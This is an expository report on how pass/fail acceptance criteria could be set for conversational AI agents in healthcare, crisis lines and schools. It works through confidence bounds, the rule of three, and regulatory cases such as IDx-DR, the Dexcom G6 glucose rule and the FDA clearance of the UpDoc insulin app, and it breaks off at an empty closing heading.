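# Acceptance criteria for general conversational agents in medicine, crisis support and education

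## What an acceptance criterion contains

An acceptance criterion is a test result, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before anyone may use it for a stated purpose. Regulators have long applied such criteria to medical devices. Applying them to general conversational agents, such as ChatGPT, is newer and harder. These agents accept any input in ordinary language and give open-ended replies, which they produce with a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text). A hospital, crisis line or school that wants to use such an agent must decide what test result it has to reach before it may advise patients, talk with callers who are thinking of suicide, or teach pupils.

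An acceptance criterion needs more than an accuracy percentage. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app advertised as detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well while missing every case.

### The parts of a criterion

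Take a clinic that wants a chatbot to tell adult patients, at night, whether a new symptom needs emergency care. A complete criterion for it has eight parts:

- Intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting: registered adult patients, at night, asking about a new symptom.
- Endpoint, the outcome that decides success or failure: the share of true emergencies that the chatbot sends to emergency care.
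- Comparator, the yardstick for the result: the clinic's night nurses, or a fixed number if the study has no comparison group.
- Threshold: 90%, say.
- Test population: every night caller over six months whose problem doctors later judged to be an emergency.
- Test environment: shadow deployment, in which the chatbot runs on real calls and the clinic records its replies but nobody acts on them.
- Decision rule, which turns the data into a yes or a no: the chatbot passes only if the data rule out a true rate below 90%.
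- Consequence of failure: the clinic does not launch, and the developer may try again only with a changed system and fresh cases.

The criterion in this example is incomplete, because a chatbot that sent every caller to the emergency department would score 100%. The clinic therefore needs a second endpoint, the share of callers sent there needlessly, with its own threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting such measures separately, because a blended score hides how much weight each kind of error carries.

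Setting the threshold, such as whether a chatbot should match the average nurse or the best one, takes a judgement about tolerable harm that statistics cannot supply. It also depends on the system's job. In the melanoma case, a system that replaces yearly checks by a dermatologist ought to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level. Experts seem to agree more readily on the other parts of a criterion. In November 2024 a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed devices built on generative AI. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), the advisers wanted to see the intended use, the care setting, performance in different populations, repeatability and the rate of hallucinations (invented content). The minutes give no number for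 any threshold. When one member asked about thresholds, a speaker from radiology replied that performance would be rated by clinical skill level and that unsafe reports would be kept out until they met the thresholds.

The FDA's 2013 guidance on pivotal studies, the decisive clinical studies of a device, states that subjects should reflect the people for whom the manufacturer intends the device, and that results from subjects chosen for convenience may not apply to anyone else. This counts against testing a chatbot only on tidy questions typed by doctors. The guidance also describes the usual pivotal study for diagnostic devices, which is close to shadow deployment. Investigators compare the device's results with a reference standard, the judgement or measurement they treat as correct, but do not use the device's results to manage the patient.

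All the parts need to be set before the test, because a developer who sees the results first can nearly always find some endpoint on which the system did well. The European Commission's *Article 9*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. The Act sets no values for these, and no adopted standard explains what its "appropriate level of accuracy" means. The duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their start dates as December 2027 for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes some in education, and August 2028 for products covered by existing safety law, such as medical devices.

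Much of what companies publish about their agents lacks one of these parts. A benchmark is an established test set with predetermined metrics, and its scores rank models but don't come with a pass mark. Adding a pass mark would only partly fix this. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) cites an experiment in which small changes to a well-known programming benchmark cut the scores of 51 models by 39.4% on average, which suggests the models had been fitted to the test. It also cites models that did well on multiple-choice medical questions but struggled with more complex clinical scenarios.

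A safety policy, such as "the assistant directs users at risk to a helpline", describes intended behaviour without measuring it. A monitoring metric, such as a weekly count of complaints, does not determine any decision until someone writes down the count at which the service will be stopped.

### Three forms of threshold

A performance goal is a fixed number that the system must beat in a study without a comparison group. US rules for glucose monitors work this way. In the clinic's case, the goal is to catch 90% of emergencies, and a chatbot that catches 186 out of 200 has an observed result of 93%. The FDA generally advises against performance goals that originate with the manufacturer. It also ranks performance goals below objective performance criteria, which are fixed numbers derived from pooled data on a mature technology. Conversational agents have little such data.

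A superiority threshold requires the agent to do better than the comparator. Suppose a school randomly assigns pupils to an AI tutor or to ordinary homework help, and 68% of the AI-tutored pupils pass the end-of-unit test compared with 60% of the others, an observed gain of 8 percentage points.

A non-inferiority criterion allows the agent to perform worse than the comparator, up to a margin chosen beforehand. If nurses direct 90% of callers to the right level of care and a chatbot directs 88%, the 2-point shortfall is within a margin of 5 points. A clinic might accept that shortfall from a service that answers immediately at three in the morning. But the clinic has to justify the margin, because each point means that one more caller in every hundred could be sent to the wrong level of care.

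All three systems appear to have passed. Whether they have depends on the size of the test, because another sample of callers or pupils would have given somewhat different percentages. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values still compatible with the data at that level of confidence, and the confidence bound is the end of the range that matters for the decision. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency, judges superiority and non-inferiority by where the whole interval lies. Used this way, a two-sided 95% interval limits the chance of wrongly passing a treatment that sits just at the threshold to 2.5%. Here are the three examples at two test sizes, with the same observed result at each size:

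| Threshold | Observed | Smaller test: 95% interval | Larger test: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance goal: above 90% | 93% | 89% to 96% (200 cases), fails | 91% to 94% (1,000 cases), passes |
| Superiority: difference above 0 | +8 points | −1 to +17 (200 per group), fails | +2 to +14 (500 per group), passes |
| Non-inferiority: difference above −5 | −2 points | −6.3 to +2.3 (400 per group), fails | −4.7 to +0.7 (1,000 per group), passes |

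A rule based on the observed average would have passed all six. About half the time, it would also pass a chatbot whose true rate was exactly 90%, no matter how large the test is.

Careless testing tends to make two treatments look alike, which makes superiority harder to show but non-inferiority easier. If every test call is an obvious heart attack, nurse and chatbot will both score near 100% and the chatbot will pass, even though it was never tested on difficult calls. EMA calls a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists "assay sensitivity", and warns that doubts about it can make a comparison uninterpretable. Even when a treatment meets the margin, the agency still weighs the benefits, the risks and the quality of the trial before deciding whether to approve it.

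### What a clean test proves

Averages are unsuitable for measuring severe failures, meaning replies that could lead to death or lasting harm, because one such reply in a thousand barely changes an accuracy score. Testers therefore count these failures separately, and developers hope to report none.

How much that proves follows from a short calculation. Let p be the true probability of a severe failure in one trial. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − p, and in n independent trials it is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

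(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

With 250 clean trials, the bound is 1.2%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean trials, and 1 in a million requires about 3 million. These bounds put the entire 5% on one side. Under the stricter two-sided convention in the table above, the 3 becomes 3.7.

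Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) brought it to the attention of surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. None of the published series it analysed included a major injury to a blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with a true rate from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

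The same arithmetic is worrying for chatbots because they hold so many conversations. A service that passes 3,000 trials without a severe failure and then holds a million conversations a year could, at the bound, produce 1,000 severe failures a year. That is the worst case, and the true number may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that.

The rule also applies within subgroups, as the drug-safety paper *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 150 of the 3,000 trials involve teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 2%.

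A decision rule also has to cover what happens when the agent fails during testing. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a developer who sees a single failure needs roughly 4,700 trials in all to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. Even a good agent, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Without a rule on retesting, its developer will be tempted to call the failure a fluke and start again, and the developer of a bad agent could do the same.

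Winkler, Smith and Fryback raise a serious objection to relying on this bound in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They argue for a Bayesian analysis, which combines the test data with a prior, a description of what the analyst believed beforehand. In their view, an analyst should use all the available information, and cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. They also show that priors meant to express ignorance can conflict. After 250 trials without a failure, for instance, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of about 1.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.8%.

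The point about wasted information is fair, especially where a developer has good data on a nearly identical earlier version. But when failures are this rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and whoever has the most information for setting it usually wants to sell the product. For a public pass mark, 3/n has the advantage that anyone can check it.

### Why open-ended agents fit badly

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the population that will use the product, and that the product does not change. All three assumptions are hard to meet when testing a conversational agent.

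A general conversational agent can receive an unlimited range of inputs. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its advisory committee, the FDA calls it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input. The open range of outputs also makes the intended use less clear. The FDA's example is an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug. Without sufficient controls, a generative version might also recommend a different combination, which is a treatment suggestion that nobody planned or tested. Good test results on the intended questions don't establish how the app will respond to other questions.

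An agent can reply differently to the same prompt, and a slight change of wording can also change its reply. Repeating each prompt captures the first kind of variation, but it is a poor substitute for using varied prompts. A tester can send 250 prompts twelve times each and get 3,000 replies without a failure. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, those replies carry little more information than 250 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 1.2% than 0.1%.

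Conversations are also long. If each reply had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of severe failure, a conversation of forty replies would have a nearly 4% chance. Real replies are not independent, since an early mistake stays in the conversation and later replies build on it. It therefore makes sense to test a crisis line on whole conversations, which makes each trial slower and more expensive. No panel of clinicians could grade three million of them. A second language model could, but Garcia and colleagues warn that its errors would carry over into the assessment. A grader that misses half of all severe failures doubles the bound to 6/n.

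A bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to the version tested, and products change after testing. The company that sells a medical chatbot often builds it on another supplier's model. The FDA notes that such a company may have little control over that model, or even knowledge of it, but remains responsible for the device. The trade outlet HLTH (2026) lists other parts that can change, including prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs). After an update, the developer must either rerun the trials or give evidence that the change could not have affected the result.

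### The US routes to market

In the United States, a product's intended use largely determines whether anyone outside the company checks its acceptance criteria. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. Products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle generally fall outside this definition, as does ordinary school tutoring software.

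The FDA has three main routes for devices that need review before sale. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. A low- or moderate-risk device can get 510(k) clearance if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. If no predicate exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can request De Novo authorization. In August 2026 the FDA invited comment on assessing generative devices for competency, an idea it took from the training and evaluation of physicians.

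The 510(k) route is the hardest of the three to apply to a conversational agent. Clearance depends on comparing the device's intended use and technology with those of a predicate, and in 2024 the FDA thought a generative device would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from a non-generative predicate, even if both had the same intended use.

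## Medical devices approved against fixed numbers: eye screening and glucose monitors

Two devices authorized in the US through the De Novo route in 2018 had to meet fixed numerical criteria, and both sets of criteria are public. The Dexcom G6, authorized on 27 March, is a glucose monitor with a sensor under the skin. IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), authorized on 11 April, is software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Patients and clinics act directly on what these devices report, though neither device holds a conversation.

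### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors can treat it well if they find it early, but fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR lets primary care clinics check for the disease. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy, no more than mild retinopathy, or insufficient image quality.

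*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer-funded trial behind the authorization. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and also took a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three readers at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's results, and their majority grades were the reference standard.

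The trial also kept the manufacturer away from its own product. An outside company locked the software before the first patient arrived, did all the maintenance during the trial and held the results until the end.

819 participants had both a grade and a usable result from the software. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom a test catches) of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity (the share of people without the condition whom a test clears) of 89.5%. Partway through, the trial began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. The primary results, from a statistical model that corrected the specificity for this change, were a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

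### Which number was the threshold?

The paper's abstract compares these results with thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' online copy of the device's file, *IDx-DR*, gives the same thresholds. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the device would have failed if the lower bound had needed to exceed 85%.

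The paper's methods section has the explanation. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%, each with a one-sided error of 2.5%. The better-known 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, meaning the performance that the planners assumed when they worked out how many patients to enrol. One can check this from the planned sample. To tell a true rate of 85% from one of 75%, with an 85% chance of success, the standard formula gives

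n = [(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 149

and 149 is the number of diseased patients that Abràmoff and colleagues planned for.

Under the rule in the methods section, a device that caught 161 of the 198 patients with the disease, or 81%, would have passed. It is less clear whether the FDA would have authorized it, since the agency's summary mentions only the higher figures. To lift the lower bound above 85% with the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed roughly 750 people with the disease, nearly four times as many as it had. The trial therefore did not establish a true sensitivity above 85%, though a reader who sees only "87.2% (>85%)" could easily conclude that it did.

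Neither document derives the thresholds from an estimate of harm. Both attribute the 85% and 82.5% to regulatory requirements and "anticipated enrollment numbers", so the thresholds partly reflect the size of trial the company expected to run. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. A floor of 75% looks less lenient beside those figures, although this trial did not test ophthalmologists against the software.

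The FDA tolerates some missed cases of retinopathy because the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed. That is a good reason to accept a device that misses one case in eight, but it would not justify accepting a chatbot that overlooks heart attacks, which need immediate treatment.

### What the headline figures leave out

The software gave 33 graded participants no result because their images were too poor, and the trial left them out of the sensitivity figure. Ten of them had the disease, and counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to 83%. Leaving them out is defensible because clinics following the label retest such patients or refer them to a specialist, so a missing result leads to a safe next step. The trial also reported that the software gave a result 96.1% of the time, which shows that it did not reach its accuracy by giving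 no result in the hard cases.

Another 40 participants had no usable grade from the reading centre. As a worst case, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity then dropped to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%. The lower bound was still above 75%, but the estimate would have failed any rule that required at least 85%.

An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. The share of missed cases was about four times as high in the clinics. The paper attributes this to less skilled photographers, a reference standard based on a larger area of the retina than the software received, and patients who had not been preselected. If a system that does one narrow task loses ten points between the laboratory and the clinic, a chatbot's benchmark score is weak evidence of how it will do with patients.

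The numbers apply only to this product. The FDA requires later devices of the same type to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but it sets no required values for either. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists different goals for a competing device that the FDA cleared in 2022: sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%.

The sensitivity threshold counts every missed case equally, whether the patient has moderate disease or is close to losing sight, and the published success criteria include no separate threshold for sight-threatening disease. The software caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, but with so few people the confidence interval is wide, from 86.2% to 99.9%.

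### The glucose monitor rule

The US rule for integrated continuous glucose monitors (21 CFR 862.1355) sets a separate standard for dangerous errors. These monitors take a reading every few minutes and can send it straight to an insulin pump. The FDA wrote the rule when it authorized the Dexcom G6 and published it in the Federal Register as *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022).

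Manufacturers must compare the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The required shares differ for low readings (below 70 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, or mg/dL), high readings (above 180 mg/dL) and those in between. The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound must exceed each required share, which avoids the ambiguity in the IDx-DR figures. The table also gives the bounds that the Dexcom G6 reached in adults, from the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *Dexcom G6 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*.

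| Monitor shows | Share within 15 mg/dL or 15% of the true value | Dexcom G6 | Share within 40 mg/dL or 40% | Dexcom G6 | Forbidden outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | above 85% | 85.4% | above 98% | 98.6% | any true value above 180 |
| 70 to 180 | above 70% | 71.4% | above 99% | 99.1% | (no clause) |
| Above 180 | above 80% | 82.8% | above 99% | 99.9% | any true value below 70 |

The lower limits are in mg/dL for readings below 70 mg/dL and in percentages for higher readings. Another clause requires more than 87% of all readings to fall within 20% of the true value. Under two others, no more than 1% of readings may show glucose clearly rising when it is falling fast, or clearly falling when it is rising fast.

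The rule thus allows a percentage of ordinary errors but no errors in a dangerous direction. The allowance for ordinary errors is fairly lenient, since up to three in ten readings in the middle range may be off by more than 15%. But a monitor that shows high glucose when the patient's glucose is already low could lead to a fatal dose of insulin, so one such reading in the study is enough to fail the device, however accurate its other readings are.

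A small error in a glucose reading can be more dangerous than a large one, so even though glucose is measurable, somebody had to decide which errors count as dangerous. Torimoto and Okada (2026), in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, compare two errors on a standard chart of clinical risk. A reading of 400 when the true value is 310 counts as safe, because the patient needs insulin either way. A reading of 80 when the true value is 65 counts as potentially dangerous, because it hides low blood glucose. The federal rule forbids only readings that show low glucose as high or high glucose as low, so it would treat the second error as an ordinary one.

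### How strong is the zero?

The two zero clauses have no confidence bound. They apply to the readings observed in the study, and the rule sets no minimum number of readings. A larger study helps a manufacturer meet the percentage limits because it narrows the confidence interval, but each extra reading is another chance to break a zero clause.

The Dexcom studies included 1,920 low readings from adults. If these readings were independent and included no reversals, the rule of three would put the true reversal rate below about 0.16%. But the readings came from 159 people, and errors from the same sensor tend to occur together. The published bounds indicate how much this matters. The monitor was within 15 mg/dL on 88.5% of the low readings. With independent readings, the lower bound would have been about 87.3%. The reported bound is 85.4%, as expected from roughly 300 independent readings.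 If reversals cluster to the same degree, finding none in the 1,920 readings would only rule out a rate above about 1%.

The limits are also very close to the first device's results. The Dexcom G6 performed worst in the middle glucose range, where the requirement is least strict. The FDA had probably seen the company's data when it set the limits. If so, they were fixed in advance for every later monitor, but not entirely for the G6.

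The FDA still has to use its judgement when it assesses glucose monitors for children, because the numerical limits cover adults only. For children, the manufacturer must show "similar" accuracy or justify the lack of data. When the Dexcom G6 showed low glucose in a child, it was within 15 mg/dL only 76.1% of the time, with a lower bound of 67.5%, well below the adult limit of 85%. The FDA nevertheless authorized the device for children aged two and over. The decision had some justification, because most of the error came from readings that were too low. When a child's blood glucose really was low, 87.4% of readings were within 15 mg/dL.

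A trial also cannot show that sensors made later will be accurate. According to Innolitics, Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 met the requirements of the glucose rule. In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave falsely low readings. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The notice warns that incorrect readings "over an extended period" may lead people to skip insulin or eat too much carbohydrate. The rule's accuracy limits score each reading separately, so no limit specifically covers a long run of moderate errors in one patient. The rule does require checks during manufacturing, and Torimoto and Okada recommend testing at least three production lots.

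Despite these gaps, publishing the numbers has had an effect beyond the United States. Torimoto and Okada call the US criteria a de facto global standard. Glucose monitors need a CE mark to be sold in Europe, but historically the mark came with no accuracy standard specific to them. European experts have now proposed one that draws heavily on the US criteria.

### ISO 14971 and the missing levels

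Few devices are covered by a regulation that sets numerical criteria. Manufacturers generally follow the international standard ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (current edition 2019). It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A manufacturer must list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, compare it with criteria for acceptable risk, reduce it where necessary and keep monitoring the device after it goes on sale. The criteria must be objective, but the manufacturer sets the acceptable levels.

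Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group responsible for ISO 14971, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* how a company is supposed to set its criteria for acceptable risk. Top management sets a policy, taking account of regulations, other standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. The company then writes the criteria for a particular device into a plan before evaluating its risks. Many companies use a chart that plots severity, from minor to fatal, against probability, from improbable to frequent, and marks each square as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of further work. Van Vroonhoven warns that the chart alone does not amount to criteria.

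Like the glucose rule, such a chart allows severe harms less often than mild ones. But one company can define "improbable" as one death in ten thousand uses and another as one in ten million, and both can follow the standard. ISO leaves this open because patients, doctors, manufacturers and governments weigh risks and benefits differently. They do, and a single level for everything from thermometers to pacemakers would make little sense. However, a chatbot company can then comply with ISO 14971 without any outsider having agreed to its level of acceptable harm, and the file that records the level is usually confidential.

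The standard requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use they did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. This requirement suits chatbots well, because people will predictably ask a symptom checker about their medication, their child or their wish to die.

### What carries over to a conversational agent

Much of the IDx-DR procedure would work for a chatbot without changes. A developer can lock the system, give an outside company custody of the results, test with the people who will use the product, report how often the system declines to answer, and state whether a threshold applies to the estimate or to the confidence bound.

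The numbers are harder to transfer to conversational agents, because both devices have a limited range of inputs, one kind of output and a correct answer that can be measured. Investigators in the main Dexcom study deliberately raised and lowered the blood glucose of participants aged 13 and over so that the test would cover the monitor's range, from 40 to 400 mg/dL. Conversations have no such scale, so a tester cannot know which kinds of conversation a test has missed.

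Bounded inputs also make updates easy to test. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the manufacturer tested a later version of the eye software by running it on the stored images of 850 participants from the original trial. Dexcom did much the same with raw sensor data. A stored conversation can test a new version of a chatbot only up to the first reply. If the new version asks a different question, the patient's recorded answer no longer fits, and the developer needs new patients or a simulated user, a program that plays the patient.

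Repeatability is simple to score when a device gives only one kind of output. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and IDx-DR gave the same result every time for 23 of them. Repeatability is harder to score for a chatbot because someone has to read the replies and compare them. Two differently worded replies may be equally good, or one may omit the advice to go to hospital.

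The most serious obstacle to testing chatbots this way is the lack of a measurable truth to compare their replies with, though eye screening partly shares this problem. A laboratory analyser measures a patient's glucose, but the grade of a retina is a human judgement, made reliable by an established scale, trained readers and a majority vote. Clinicians could judge in the same way whether a caller needed emergency care, and a developer could then hold the chatbot's advice on that one question to a fixed number. The test would not cover the rest of the reply, such as the reassurance, the suggested painkiller or the answer to whatever the caller asks next. Under the glucose rule, a computer can find every forbidden reading by comparing two numbers. For a chatbot, experts would first have to agree on which replies to forbid, and then someone would have to recognize them in ordinary language.

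## An insulin assistant cleared by the FDA: UpDoc

UpDoc is a prescription app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Patients can report their glucose readings to a conversational agent and get their next instructions from it, by voice or text chat. The FDA (2025) received the company's application on 29 September and cleared the app on 23 December, 85 days later. The median for AI devices cleared that year was 142 days, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026).

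### How the app divides the work

A clinician first enters a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target glucose range, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if the patient reports high or low glucose or certain symptoms. At home, the patient reports readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken. The software's Conversation Service handles the dialogue with the patient, and its Clinical Service computes the next dose from the clinician's settings. The Clinical Service is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

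Suppose a patient takes 20 units a day, the plan aims for a morning glucose between 80 and 130 mg/dL, and recent readings average 160. The rules then allow a dose increase, by default of at most 20%, to 24 units. The next increase must wait three to ten days, depending on the insulin. Decreases can happen daily, and several in a row trigger a review by the clinician.

The app records whether a symptom is present without interpreting it. If the plan covers the symptom, the app may change the dose or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does not cover it, the app always locks, so UpDoc, like the eye-screening software, can safely give no answer.

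### Equivalent to a calculator

UpDoc took the 510(k) route and chose as its predicate the d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator that the FDA cleared in 2019. Patients type their readings into d-Nav on a keypad. In the summary that the FDA published with the clearance letter, the company lists voice and chat entry and the handling of symptoms among the key differences, and concludes that the app raises no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

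The FDA accepted this, although in 2024 it had expected generative devices to raise different questions from their non-generative predicates. The likely reason, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, is that the use was narrow and the risks were well controlled (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026).

The choice of route also affected the criteria. The Dexcom G6 came with a new rule and numerical limits, but UpDoc joined an existing category, drug dose calculators, which the FDA regulates under an old rule for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators". That rule is sparse, as Innolitics points out. It has no detailed list of special controls and does not specify how often a dose calculator must be right or how well it must understand speech.

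### The evidence behind the clearance

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc has "Not applicable" under its headings for non-clinical performance and clinical studies. The company did run software, cybersecurity and human factors tests, which the FDA describes elsewhere in the summary, but nobody tested the cleared app in a clinical study for this application.

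In the human factors study, patients and clinicians did the tasks that matter most for safety. The FDA concluded that people could use the app without errors that might endanger them. The summary does not give the number of participants, the tasks or the number of mistakes, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the error rate. The software documentation met the requirements for a "major level of concern", which applies because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm.

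This evidence is defensible for the dose calculation, because an engineer can check a fixed formula directly and d-Nav already did much the same job. There is much less evidence for the conversation, which d-Nav did not have. The summary contains no threshold for how accurately the agent must record what patients tell it, or for the safety of its replies.

The company's own summary states that "no clinical testing was performed". HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that evidence from a Stanford trial supported the clearance, but the FDA's published record cites no such trial.

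*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports an eight-week trial of an earlier system in 32 adults with type 2 diabetes. Half checked in daily with a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker, and the assistant adjusted their insulin by rules their clinician had approved. Clinicians adjusted the other half's doses as usual. In the voice group, 13 of 16 patients reached their glucose target, compared with 4 of 16 in the other group. The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days without it.

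That is a large effect for a small trial, but the 95% interval for the difference in patients reaching the target is wide, from 21 to 91 percentage points. Patients with the assistant also had more dose adjustments, 7.3 on average compared with 1.6, and Nayak and colleagues think frequent adjustment was one of the main causes of the improvement. They did not compare the assistant with an ordinary app that used the same rules, so the trial can't show how much the voice contributed.

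It is also weak evidence of safety. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood glucose, but with 16 patients using the assistant, the absence of episodes only rules out a true rate above about 17% over eight weeks.

The FDA cleared a different system from the one in the trial. Sharif Vakili, who helped run the trial and is now UpDoc's chief executive, told Healthcare Innovation that the trial used a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time" (*Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*). The company was founded three months after the trial ended, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026).

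### Exact numbers for future changes

The explicit numbers in the FDA's summary are in UpDoc's predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and their tests. The FDA approves the plan in advance, so the company can release changes that stay within it without a new application. Only about one in ten AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan, according to a count that IntuitionLabs cites.

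The plan lets the company adjust default settings, add newly approved insulins, add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, redesign or translate the app, and accept data in new ways. Before releasing any of these changes, it must meet the following criteria from the FDA summary:

- The new version passes 100% of the automated software tests.
- Data imported from another source match manually entered values exactly, with "zero tolerance for deviation".
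- The rate of incorrect unit conversions is zero.
- The dosing logic stays deterministic, and the core clinical decisions stay the same.

Requiring perfection is reasonable here because each check has a known right answer. Many countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre, and a program can confirm that the app converts a reading of 7 to 126 mg/dL. The program can also test the dosing rule where mistakes are most likely, such as at a reading exactly on the edge of the target range. Deterministic code that handles a case correctly once will do so every time under the same conditions, so the sampling problem behind the rule of three mostly disappears.

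How demanding a 100% pass rate is depends on the tests, and the summary does not give their number or content. The "zero tolerance" criterion is also much harder to interpret if it applies to voice commands, which the plan lists among the new ways of entering data. It would then require that the agent never mishear a number, whatever the patient's accent or the background noise, and no finite test could establish that. An agent that made no errors in 3,000 spoken test readings could still mishear ten readings a day if 10,000 patients each reported one daily.

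The listed changes do not include replacing the language model. The company itself first assesses whether a change outside the plan needs a new application, and it must file one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The published record does not identify any model or version, so outsiders would have trouble telling that the model had been replaced.

### Did the FDA clear a language model?

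On 25 June 2026, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced that its product was the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's summary does not mention language models. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics wondered whether UpDoc was referring to a newer clearance that was not yet public. Later accounts, including HLTH's, take the announcement to mean the December clearance. Innolitics also cites reports from 2024 that UpDoc was using several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

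However, a spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the trade outlet MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device. In the same September 2026 article, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The article quotes Vakili on the need for regulation but does not mention UpDoc's clearance.

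The disagreement does not seem to come from an unusual definition, since the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper counts models that generate text as generative AI (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Perhaps the agency classifies UpDoc by the function it reviewed, the dose calculation, and regards the language model as a way of entering data, which would fit the phrase "in a regulated way". The version under review may also have used simpler speech software, or the spokesperson may have overlooked the case. The public documents do not settle which explanation is right. Under any of them, the clearance is poor evidence of what the FDA would require from a conversation that a language model generates.

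### What the fixed rules can and cannot contain

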